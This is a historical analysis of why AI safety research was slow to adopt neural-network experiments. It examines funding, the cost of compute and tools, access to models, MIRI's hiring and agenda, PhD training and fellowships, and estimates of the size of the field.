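|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million | 5 years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years |
| March 2017 | FHI | $2.0 million | – |
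| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | 2 years |

The Berkeley centre is the clearest case of money making something possible. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks and already had grants from FLI, the US military's research agency DARPA and a British trust. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), he would not have announced such a centre without substantial new funding. The centre's proposed topics included how machines can infer what people value from their behaviour, and what to do when those values are inconsistent. Neural networks are one tool for such questions, and Farquhar classed the centre under deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. The money probably led to some neural network research there, by academics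 who already knew how to do it.

The OpenAI grant was worth $10 million a year, more than the entire field had spent in 2016, but little of it was budgeted for safety. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI itself, and that Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, joined OpenAI's board and took on joint oversight of its safety work. OpenAI had already been doing safety research for about a year, so the grant cannot have started it.

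*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) describes a grant to FHI, which mostly worked on strategy. In June 2018 MIRI received a smaller grant of $150,000 for stipends to help programmers move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018).

Grants specifically for computing power came later. Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley lab $2.59 million over three years for computers, more than the whole field spent in 2014. By the time of that grant, useful experiments had become more expensive, and a group with MIRI's early budget could not have afforded them.

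### Where neural network research followed the money

Safety research on neural networks grew fastest at companies. Farquhar's breakdown puts $0.70 million under deep reinforcement learning in 2015, all of it at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. This may be too high, since it includes $150,000 for OpenAI, which opened only in December. For 2016 the breakdown lists $1.65 million, about 35 percent of all technical spending, with all but $50,000 of the $1.65 million at the same three companies. It puts MIRI's entire budget under "logic".

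These companies did not depend on donations. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, yet Farquhar estimates that DeepMind spent nothing on safety that year. Lack of money cannot explain this. When a rich company does not pay for safety research, the obstacle is its priorities, or that nobody asked it to.

New funding had mixed effects at universities and non-profits. At Berkeley, it went to people with machine learning skills, and some of it paid for work on neural networks. FLI's grants also went to many people with those skills but paid for little deep learning, possibly because the grants were so small. At MIRI, the first large increase in funding paid for more theory. Money seems to have led to experiments mainly where the recipients already had the skills and the interest, which is consistent with money being necessary but seldom the only thing missing.

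### Whether the research agenda kept budgets small

A theory can also keep a group's budget small, if funders doubt the theory. This happened to MIRI at least once, when Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year. The difference of $1 million a year was more than half of what MIRI spent in 2016.

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work unusually thoroughly before deciding. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed MIRI's five best recent results, and its programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on the research agenda. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might manage in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might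 fund. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning was a further worry.

The four advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who all co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They were hardly neutral between theory and machine learning, though Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress.

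MIRI's theory did reduce the grant it received in 2016, but this only weakly supports the idea that the theory delayed neural network research by limiting the budget, because a larger grant would have paid for more researchers at an institute that worked mainly on agent foundations. Before 2016, MIRI relied largely on donations from people who believed in its approach, and there is little evidence that its income was low because of doubts about its agenda rather than the obscurity of the whole subject.

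Open Philanthropy's change of mind about MIRI in 2017 fits this explanation even less well. Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its $3.75 million grant. The first was that it had made other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. The second, given in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. MIRI thus received its largest grant so far partly because of its theoretical work, so it had little financial reason to give up theory for neural networks.

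## What neural-network experiments cost and who could run them

Graphics cards were cheap compared with salaries in 2014, so a shortage of computing power could explain the delay only if useful safety experiments needed far more than a few cards. Researchers at the time published enough about their hardware to check this.

### The hardware behind well-known results

AlexNet was developed at a university and trained on gaming hardware. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost about $500 each at launch. The network was too big for one card's memory, so they put half of it on each.

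AlexNet's low hardware cost was typical of its time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates the computing power behind well-known results and finds that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards. One of these was VGG, an image classifier from Oxford, which also housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

| System | Year | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
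| AlexNet, image classifier | 2012 | 2 gaming cards | 5 to 6 days |
| VGG, image classifier | 2014 | 4 gaming cards | 15 days |
| DQN, Atari player | 2015 | 1 professional card | 8 days per game |
| A3C, Atari player | 2016 | 16 ordinary processor cores | 4 days per game |
| AlphaGo, Go player | 2016 | 50 cards | about 4 weeks |
| Google's neural architecture search | 2016 | 800 professional cards | 28 days |
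| GPT, language model | 2018 | 8 cards | 1 month |

DQN is a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from screen pixels by trial and error. Its successor, A3C, needed no graphics card. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) report in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that A3C beat the best earlier Atari results in half the training time. DeepMind also had a version of DQN that ran on 130 machines and, on many games, reached the original's score over 20 times faster. A large company could therefore get results in hours that took others days.

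Most groups could not have built AlphaGo, though training was less of an obstacle than everything else the project required. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 needed 176 graphics cards and 1,202 ordinary processors just to play. OpenAI never published how long it trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but two recent Brown University graduates rebuilt the largest version that summer with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing donated by Google.

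### Three experiments at the prices of their time

Researchers could rent this hardware instead of buying it. Amazon began renting out graphics processors by the hour in November 2010 (All Things Distributed, *Expanding the Cloud*, 2010). In August 2014 a machine with one such processor cost $0.65 an hour, or $0.0641 an hour for spare capacity that Amazon could take back at any moment, according to *Running Theano on EC2* (2014), a blog post by a programmer at Spotify. By October 2016 Amazon was renting out 16 newer processors for $14.40 an hour, or $0.90 each (AIwire, *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability*, 2016). These were about as fast as the professional cards in the table above.

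| Experiment | Who could run it | Processor-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain AlexNet, 2014 | A hobbyist | 172 | $0.65 | $112 |
| Compare two Atari agents, 2016 | A small non-profit | 9,600 | $0.90 | $8,640 |
| Neural architecture search, 2016 | A large laboratory | 537,600 | $0.90 | $483,840 |

OpenAI estimates that training AlexNet took 500 million billion arithmetic operations. The processor that Amazon rented out in 2014 could do at most about 2.45 trillion a second. OpenAI assumes that training uses a third of a processor's peak speed, in this case about 0.81 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 618,000 seconds, or 172 hours, and cost $11 on spare capacity.

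The Atari experiment represents a typical small safety study. Suppose a non-profit wants to know whether a change to DQN makes it less likely to exploit a flaw in how a game keeps score. It trains the agent with and without the change on five games, and repeats each run five times because results vary by chance. That makes 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 runs, each lasting eight days, or 192 hours. Running them would cost about as much as one researcher for one to two weeks, based on Open Philanthropy's 2016 figure of $250,000 to $375,000 a year per researcher.

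Real projects need more runs than the final paper shows. Mnih and colleagues ran 50 experiments with different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and averaged the best five. With 50 runs per game instead of five, the non-profit's bill rises to $86,400. MIRI could have paid that in 2016, but it would have been about 5% of the $1.75 million it spent that year.

The large laboratory in the third example is Google, which had a program design and train 12,800 small image classifiers to find a good design. The search used 800 cards for 28 days, which gives the hours in the table (800 × 28 × 24). It would have cost more than a quarter of what MIRI spent that year. But the average classifier took only 42 hours on one card, which would have cost about $38, so anybody could have trained one.

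Costs at the frontier then rose very fast. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. On Amazon's 2016 processors, the same computation would have taken about 30 million hours and cost $27 million. That figure overstates what Google paid, because Google used its own specialised chips. OpenAI guessed in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars to buy.

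*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) records what one project actually cost. As a side project, Rahtz reproduced the 2017 work in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements. It took 442 hours of graphics processor time and thousands of hours on ordinary processors, some of them free on a university cluster, and cost about $850 over eight months. Rahtz was "horrified" by this, and guessed that somebody would need about $25,000 to not worry about computing costs at all. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and giving each of them that much would have cost $175,000, a tenth of its spending that year.

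Some researchers found the hardware a serious obstacle. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, call the computing needed to repeat DQN's original experiments in full an "immense barrier" to those without the newest machines. They cut the training time for one game on a single gaming card from 25 hours to nine. DeepMind had tested DQN on 49 games, so one run of each would still take 18 days on that card, down from 51. That is a handicap for a student who needs to match a published benchmark, but a safety group that wanted to study a new kind of failure could have picked two or three games.

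### Tools, and the skill they replaced

Renting a processor was easier than making it do anything useful. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own code for the graphics cards, and a network that learns also needs formulas for how its error changes with every weight. Before good tools existed, researchers often worked these out and programmed them by hand, and one mistake could ruin the training without causing an error message. The main tools arrived in this order:

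- 2007: A group at the University of Montreal starts Theano, which derives those formulas automatically and runs the result on a graphics card.
- 2012: AlexNet's code becomes public. The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play Atari games.
- 2013: Berkeley researchers release Caffe, a toolkit for image networks. Within a year its users are sharing networks that they have already trained.
- 2015: Google releases TensorFlow.
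- 2016: OpenAI releases Gym, a collection of ready-made tasks for agents that learn by trial and error.
- 2017: Facebook releases PyTorch, which makes networks easier to write and debug.

In 2014 the Spotify programmer still spent hours trying to get Theano to work on Amazon's machines before finding that a colleague had prepared a working copy. AWS's *New P2 Instance Type for Amazon EC2* (2016) later announced Amazon's own ready-made system, with Theano, Caffe, TensorFlow and two other toolkits installed and tested.

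From about 2014, a good programmer could train a standard image classifier without knowing how to program a graphics card, and by 2016 this was fairly easy. Getting something new to work remained hard. Rahtz expected to need three months and took eight. One bug, in how the program scaled its rewards and images, took a couple of months to find, and getting the system to work in a simple test world took four times as long as writing the first version. Better hardware would have shortened the waits between attempts, but Rahtz would still have had to find the bug. A mathematician with no such experience would presumably have been slower still, so a shortage of trained people explains the late turn to deep learning better than a shortage of machines does.

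### Access to models

A group with enough computers for its experiments may still lack the model it wants to study. It depends on the company that trained the model to publish the weights, or at least to describe the training well enough for others to repeat it.

Before 2019, researchers could usually get the major models or their code. From 2014 they could download the weights of AlexNet-like networks, which saved them the cost of training. DeepMind published DQN's code in 2015, and Google did the same with BERT, a language model, in 2018. By 2021, about 3 percent of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, studied BERT or ran experiments on it, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). DeepMind did keep AlphaGo private, but volunteers later rebuilt its successor from the published description.

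OpenAI broke with this practice when it presented GPT-2 in February 2019, releasing only a small version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights. It withheld the full model because, it said, people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It also called the decision an experiment in responsible publication, meant to give others time to think about the consequences. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

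GPT-3, over a hundred times larger, appeared in 2020. OpenAI did not release its weights at all, but let approved users send it text over the internet and get text back. OpenAI explained that selling access would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could have run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

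This kind of access lets outsiders test how a model behaves, but not look inside it or retrain it as they like, so the restriction hindered some safety research. But it came too late to explain why anybody avoided neural networks between 2012 and 2018. Outsiders had to wait nine months for the full GPT-2, but a group that wanted to practise on a language model could use the small version from the first day.

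### Why today's compute gap says little about 2014

Universities now have far less computing power than the leading companies. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical one could use four graphics processors for a few days at a time. Of those who answered, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 processors, according to the news site Transformer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from a university.

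A small non-profit was less limited by computing power in 2014 than it is today. Four graphics cards were twice what AlexNet needed in 2012, but they are only 1/25,000 of what a leading model needs now. Besiroglu and colleagues identified which of 650 notable models used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and only about 10 percent in the early 2020s.

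The gap was already opening during the delay. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) shows that companies' share of deep learning papers at the main conferences rose more steeply after 2012, mostly because of the largest technology firms. But researchers at the time do not seem to have felt shut out. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) reports interviews with people in universities and companies. Many who had moved to a company said their type of research had not fundamentally changed. One interviewee thought industry's interest had altered the course of very few academic projects.

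Even now, a few processors are enough for a lot of published work. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four processors, and researchers most often used models with public weights. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that among language-processing papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the total computing capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Most papers in both studies did not report how many processors they used, so these figures may be inaccurate. They also cover only finished work, and two thirds of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey were not satisfied with their computers.

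The experiments of 2012 have since become very cheap to repeat. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) reports that reaching AlexNet's accuracy by 2020 took 44 times less computation than it had originally. That would have cut the cost of the $112 run to about $2.50, even at 2014 prices.

### Which safety questions small networks could answer

Whether computing power was an obstacle depended on what a group wanted to find out. The dates below are rough estimates of when an outside group could first have had a suitable system.

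| Question | Smallest useful system | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Why do tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier? | An image classifier | 2013 |
| Can a network tell that an input is unlike anything in its training data? | An image classifier | 2013 |
| What do the units inside a network respond to? | A network like AlexNet | 2013 |
| Will an agent exploit a flaw in its reward, or learn to avoid being switched off? | An agent in a simple game | 2013 to 2015 |
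| Can an agent learn a task from human judgements? | An Atari player and some patient people | 2015 to 2016 |
| Does a model follow written instructions, and does it tell the truth? | A capable language model | 2019 to 2020 |
| Will a model deceive the people who supervise it? | A more capable language model | After 2020 |

The compute explanation fails its hoop test for the first five questions. Early work on adversarial examples, which bears on the first question, needed only ordinary classifiers. A well-known 2013 study of what image networks learn, which bears on the third, used one GPU for 12 days, by OpenAI's estimate. A group with MIRI's or FHI's budget could have afforded any of these experiments, but it would also have needed someone to run them and to have thought them worth running.

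No budget would have helped with the last two questions in 2014, because nobody had a language model that could follow instructions or plan a deception. Computing power was part of the reason, since GPT-3 needed an enormous amount, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. But GPT-3 also depended on the transformer, a design from 2017 that nobody had in 2014, including Google. Lack of computing power did not hold that design back, since by OpenAI's estimate the original paper used only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, worth about $1,300 at Amazon's 2016 prices.

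A researcher who cared only about deception by very capable systems thus had a decent reason, unrelated to the price of graphics cards, not to experiment on neural networks in 2014. But that reason depends on the assumption that experiments on weak systems would teach little about strong ones, which is very close to the framing explanation. Someone who expected simple failures, such as an agent exploiting its reward, to carry over to more capable systems could have started with a rented processor and a few hundred dollars.

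## Who the researchers were and how new ones were trained

Researchers needed to know how to train a network before a rented graphics processor was useful to them. At the end of 2014, none of MIRI's researchers had a known background in machine learning. A year later three out of seven did, but MIRI's research remained mathematical. A lack of trained people therefore explains MIRI's delay fairly well until 2015, but much less well afterwards.

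### MIRI's researchers from 2013 to 2017

The table lists the full-time technical researchers whom MIRI employed during these years and whose backgrounds it described, mainly in *Final fundraiser day* (2015) and on its staff page, *Our Team*. The third column gives the subject of each person's highest degree, finished or not, with logic counted as mathematics. The last column includes any study of or work with machine learning that MIRI mentioned, however slight.

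| Researcher | Joined | Degree subject | Machine learning background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder | None listed | None listed |
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 | Mathematics | None listed |
| Nate Soares | 2014 | None listed | None listed |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015 | Mathematics | Applied work at a search start-up |
| Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Computer science | Studied it at Stanford |
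| Andrew Critch | 2015 | Mathematics | Doctorate on the algebra of its models |
| Scott Garrabrant | 2015 | Mathematics | None listed |
| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | Mathematics | Deep learning at Google |
| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017 | Mathematics | Gained as an engineer at Google |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Mathematics | None listed |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | Computer science | None listed |

Seven of the eleven studied mathematics and two studied computer science. None of the listed degrees is in philosophy. Five people had some background in machine learning, but only Eisenstat had clearly worked on deep learning.

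The count leaves out Mihály Bárász, a mathematician and former Google engineer who accepted a job in 2015 but put off starting. It also leaves out interns, outside associates, the engineers MIRI recruited from 2017, and Ryan Carey, who took a junior post in 2016 and whose training MIRI did not describe in its notice. Short biographies can also mislead. Soares's biography mentions only a job as a software engineer at Google, and a "background in machine learning" could mean a few projects or years of research.

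In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky saw fairly little overlap in 2016 between the staff of safety organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. This is compatible with the table, since a master's degree or an industry job is not the same as years of published research. Most of the five would probably have needed some months of practice before they could run a new deep learning experiment.

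The evidence for FHI covers only a few people. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety there, has a doctorate in mathematics. Owain Evans won $227,212 in FLI's 2015 grant round to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences even when people behave irrationally. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he planned to do this with Taylor. So at least one person at FHI was working on learning algorithms by 2015, though not necessarily on neural networks.

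### How MIRI chose its researchers

MIRI said in 2015 that it selected for proficiency in mathematics and computer science. In practice it found many of its researchers through its own workshops, where visitors worked on its open problems. Fallenstein had attended four before joining, according to MIRI (2014). Soares worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for a workshop in December 2013, did well there and was hired. Herreshoff attended the first workshop, with Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and helped write several of MIRI's papers before joining in 2017.

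Garrabrant came to MIRI through a summer programme for prospective researchers, and then regularly posted results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI had set up this website to discuss the problems in its technical agenda and similar ones, according to its *2014 in review*. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits the hiring of Garrabrant and Bárász to that summer's workshops and a successful fundraiser.

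These workshops served as a long job interview, but they worked well only for finding people who could do MIRI's kind of mathematics. A machine learning engineer with no interest in logic had little reason to attend and little chance to do well.

MIRI knew people with other skills who worried about AI. In 2013 it met with Dario Amodei, later a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, to discuss its strategy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Steinhardt already doubted that recruiting mathematicians was the right approach. Both men later advised Open Philanthropy instead of joining MIRI.

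### Whether the staff's training shaped the agenda

MIRI seems to have set its agenda before it hired most of these researchers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that MIRI turned to mathematical research in 2013, and ten of the eleven researchers in the table joined after that, so those ten could not have caused the decision.

But MIRI already had mathematical collaborators before it hired them. Herreshoff and Bárász both attended its earliest workshops. If the volunteers had been neural network researchers, MIRI might have chosen different problems. The volunteers' training may therefore have had some influence on the agenda, which then influenced whom MIRI hired.

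The work people did after joining is better evidence. If a shortage of skills had kept MIRI from running experiments, hiring people with those skills should have led to some. Eisenstat had worked at Google on software that designs deep learning models automatically, yet MIRI (2017) announced that Eisenstat would study the foundations of reasoning and agency. Herreshoff, hired at the same time, was interested in logical uncertainty and in agents that reason about themselves. Taylor, who went on to lead work on the AAMLS agenda, is a partial exception.

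The hires show that MIRI could attract people with relevant skills, but not that it could have attracted people who wanted to use them. People who enjoyed experiments would not have applied to MIRI in the first place, and Eisenstat gave up deep learning for mathematics, presumably by choice.

In 2016, *MIRI update and fundraising case* named technical writing as one of MIRI's main bottlenecks. If MIRI had desperately needed people to train neural networks, it would probably have said so. In 2017 it advertised for software engineers to work mainly on projects related to machine learning, shortly after saying that it would soon recruit for a wider range of technical jobs. MIRI's earlier shortage of people who could train neural networks thus seems to have resulted largely from its agenda. That would make the shortage a way in which theoretical framing, or a deliberate preference for theory,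 delayed the turn to deep learning.

### What a doctorate provides

Most machine learning researchers train as doctoral students. A professor with a grant takes on a student, pays a stipend, provides access to the group's computers and suggests a first problem small enough to finish. The student writes up the result for a conference, where anonymous reviewers criticise it. After about five years and several accepted papers, the student applies for jobs. Even employers who know little about the topic can judge the candidate by those papers and the professor's letter of recommendation.

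AI safety in 2014 offered almost none of this. Few professors worked on it, so a student had hardly anyone to ask for supervision or a share of a computing cluster. MIRI published some of its 2015 papers at small conferences on logic and on artificial general intelligence, and others only as its own technical reports. Such papers would have done little to help someone get a job in a deep learning group. As late as 2021, AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI conferences, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

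Young researchers missed out on feedback and mentoring as well as publications. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing papers gives researchers quick, specific feedback and that universities give them mentors, while the safety community sometimes relies on people who work alone. The essay adds that the vagueness of safety problems may put off excellent researchers who agree that the problems matter. Supervisors often have to start by turning a vague worry into something a student can test within a few months.

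Students worried about AI risk could still get a doctorate on another topic. Steinhardt did so in machine learning at Stanford. Christiano was in Berkeley's theory of computing group when he talked to Open Philanthropy about AI risk (*Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*, 2015). This route gave them skills and credentials, but they had to spend much of their time on something else.

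Training was also slow. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014 could apply to universities that winter, start in the autumn of 2015 and finish in about 2020. Even with no other obstacles after 2014, the first researchers to take up machine learning because of the book would have reached the job market near the end of the delay. Training alone could therefore explain several years of the delay, unless the field recruited people who already had the skills.

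### Berkeley's centre and the first fellowships

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in August 2016, did recruit such people. Stuart Russell led it. The other investigators included the Berkeley computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and four computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. A student could now work on AI safety with a well-known supervisor and earn an ordinary computer science doctorate.

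Open Philanthropy funded the centre largely because it expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. It also thought that a major university would help the subject become part of mainstream machine learning. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy saw a 50 percent chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

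The centre opened too late to train many new people during the delay. Students who applied in its first winter could begin in autumn 2017 and finish around 2022. It influenced professors and students already at Berkeley sooner, because they could switch topics without moving to another university.

Open Philanthropy next paid students at other universities. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) announced five years of support for seven doctoral students in machine learning, and four more classes followed.

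| Class | Students | Applicants | Share accepted | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | under 4% | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | under 5% | $2.33 million |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | under 3% | $2.30 million |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1% | $1.00 million |
| 2022 | 11 | – | – | $1.84 million |

Open Philanthropy gave its fellowships to people who already knew machine learning or were about to study it at a leading university. In the 2018 class, Aditi Raghunathan worked on making systems reliable against adversaries, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong on what networks represent internally. Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Open Philanthropy did not tell the fellows what to study, but it chose them partly for their interest in making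 AI's long-term effects central to their research.

The number of applicants shows that by 2018 many machine learning students were willing to be associated with the subject, at least in return for several years of funding, and some may have cared mostly about the money. With over twenty applicants for every place, the field seems to have been short of positions for trained people as well as the people themselves. The supply of positions did not catch up quickly. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which describes Open Philanthropy's work since 2015, Berger and Oehlsen still find a severe bottleneck in both talent and infrastructure.

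### Learning from forums and friends

Newcomers without a supervisor learned about AI safety from websites and from one another. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). They looked at four activities. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, lists these as online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

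According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes research standards for the field, Ahmed and colleagues observed that the field relied heavily on trust and reputation. They also saw a risk that close networks and shared jargon would lead to an intellectual monoculture.

Ahmed had noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members were tightly connected but not mainstream. The study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described computer science professors who used this money to buy a term free of teaching and saw it as just another grant. Ahmed also kept meeting people who disagreed with some of the community's ideas but enjoyed its members' company.

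Ahmed is openly critical of the community, and the study mostly covers a period after the delay and does not measure how often a forum or a careers adviser changed what somebody worked on. Still, the effect may have been stronger in 2013, when there were fewer other places to learn. Someone who came to AI safety through LessWrong and MIRI's course list learned to picture AI as an ideal agent while learning that AI might be dangerous. If so, the way the field taught newcomers was one of the ways framing prolonged the delay.

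Researchers outside universities still often avoid machine learning conferences. Transformer reports that when Krueger asked them why, they tended to give three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the second reason is a lack of training, which a doctorate would have fixed. The others suggest that people who could talk to their colleagues every day saw little benefit in persuading strangers. Krueger published these answers in 2023, when money was far more plentiful than ten years earlier, so a lack of money is not needed to explain the same habit in the earlier period.

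Another reason is that conferences publish slowly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, which is too long for people who expect AI to change that quickly. This would have mattered less in 2014, when few people expected advanced AI within a few years.

The community's own venues could be hard for outsiders to enter. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, researchers must earn existing members' trust, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Having a job in AI alignment is not enough. Insularity also wastes effort. According to the publication Transformer, some language-processing researchers are frustrated that newcomers who study the inner workings of networks tend to rediscover existing methods. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds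 much of the research that Transformer criticises.

Mentoring programmes have since replaced part of what a doctorate provides. *Math for AI safety* (2026) directs mathematicians to two of them, MATS and SPAR, which match newcomers with a mentor for a first research project. MATS started in 2021, too late to train anyone during most of the delay.

### How many people there were

Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters, up from 100. To get the technical figure, McAleese listed 70 organisations and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications.

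The figures for earlier years are much less reliable, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. For example, McAleese counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010. McAleese's 2022 analysis instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The table applies both assumptions to the 2025 list.

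| Year | Technical staff if sizes never changed | Technical staff if each organisation grew steadily from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

The last column is more believable for the years of the delay. One commenter who was around in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that the published figure of about 50 was too high. Even an estimate that assumes steady growth puts DeepMind at about 13 safety researchers in 2016, but Farquhar counted three or four.

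Other errors make the count too low. The list misses people who work on safety only some of the time, and McAleese has repeatedly found organisations that earlier versions left out. Another commenter calculated from these revisions that the 2025 figure might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

About 25 people worked on AI safety in 2015, and seven of them were researchers at MIRI. One small institute's hiring choices could therefore delay the whole field's turn to deep learning, and adding three or four experimentalists would have changed the field noticeably.

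Of the 604 people in 2025, about 470 worked at organisations that did not exist in 2020. Some had moved from older groups, but the field had too few people in 2020 to fill most of these jobs. Much of the field's later shift to neural networks probably came from newcomers who had never worked on anything else, so it is weak evidence about whether the earlier researchers changed their minds.

### Academic work that the counts leave out

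In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that such counts miss most of the relevant research because many academics study how to make AI systems robust or understandable without calling it AI safety. Useful academic work includes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and adversarial training, which makes networks more reliable by training them on inputs designed to fool them.

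Leech starts with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and then estimates what share of their work helps with the control of very advanced systems. Let C be the share of AI research that makes systems more capable and S the share that makes present systems safer. Let CS be the part of capabilities work that also helps present safety, and SL the part of present safety work that also helps long-term safety. The relevant share is then

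C × CS × SL + S × SL = SL × (C × CS + S).

As an illustration, if there are 90,000 academics, C is 80 percent, S is 2 percent and CS is 5 percent, the bracket comes to 0.06. If SL is 5 percent, the relevant work equals that of 270 people. Leech then treats adjacent academic work as 80 percent less effective than direct work on the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 54 safety researchers. For comparison, Leech knew of 37 full-time researchers among people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018.

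The estimate is proportional to SL, the number people disagree about most. If SL is only 1 percent, the estimate falls from 54 to 11. Someone who believes that research on today's systems teaches nothing about superintelligence will set SL at zero, which makes the estimate zero however many academics there are. Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but warned readers not to trust the specific figures and declared an interest as a doctoral student.

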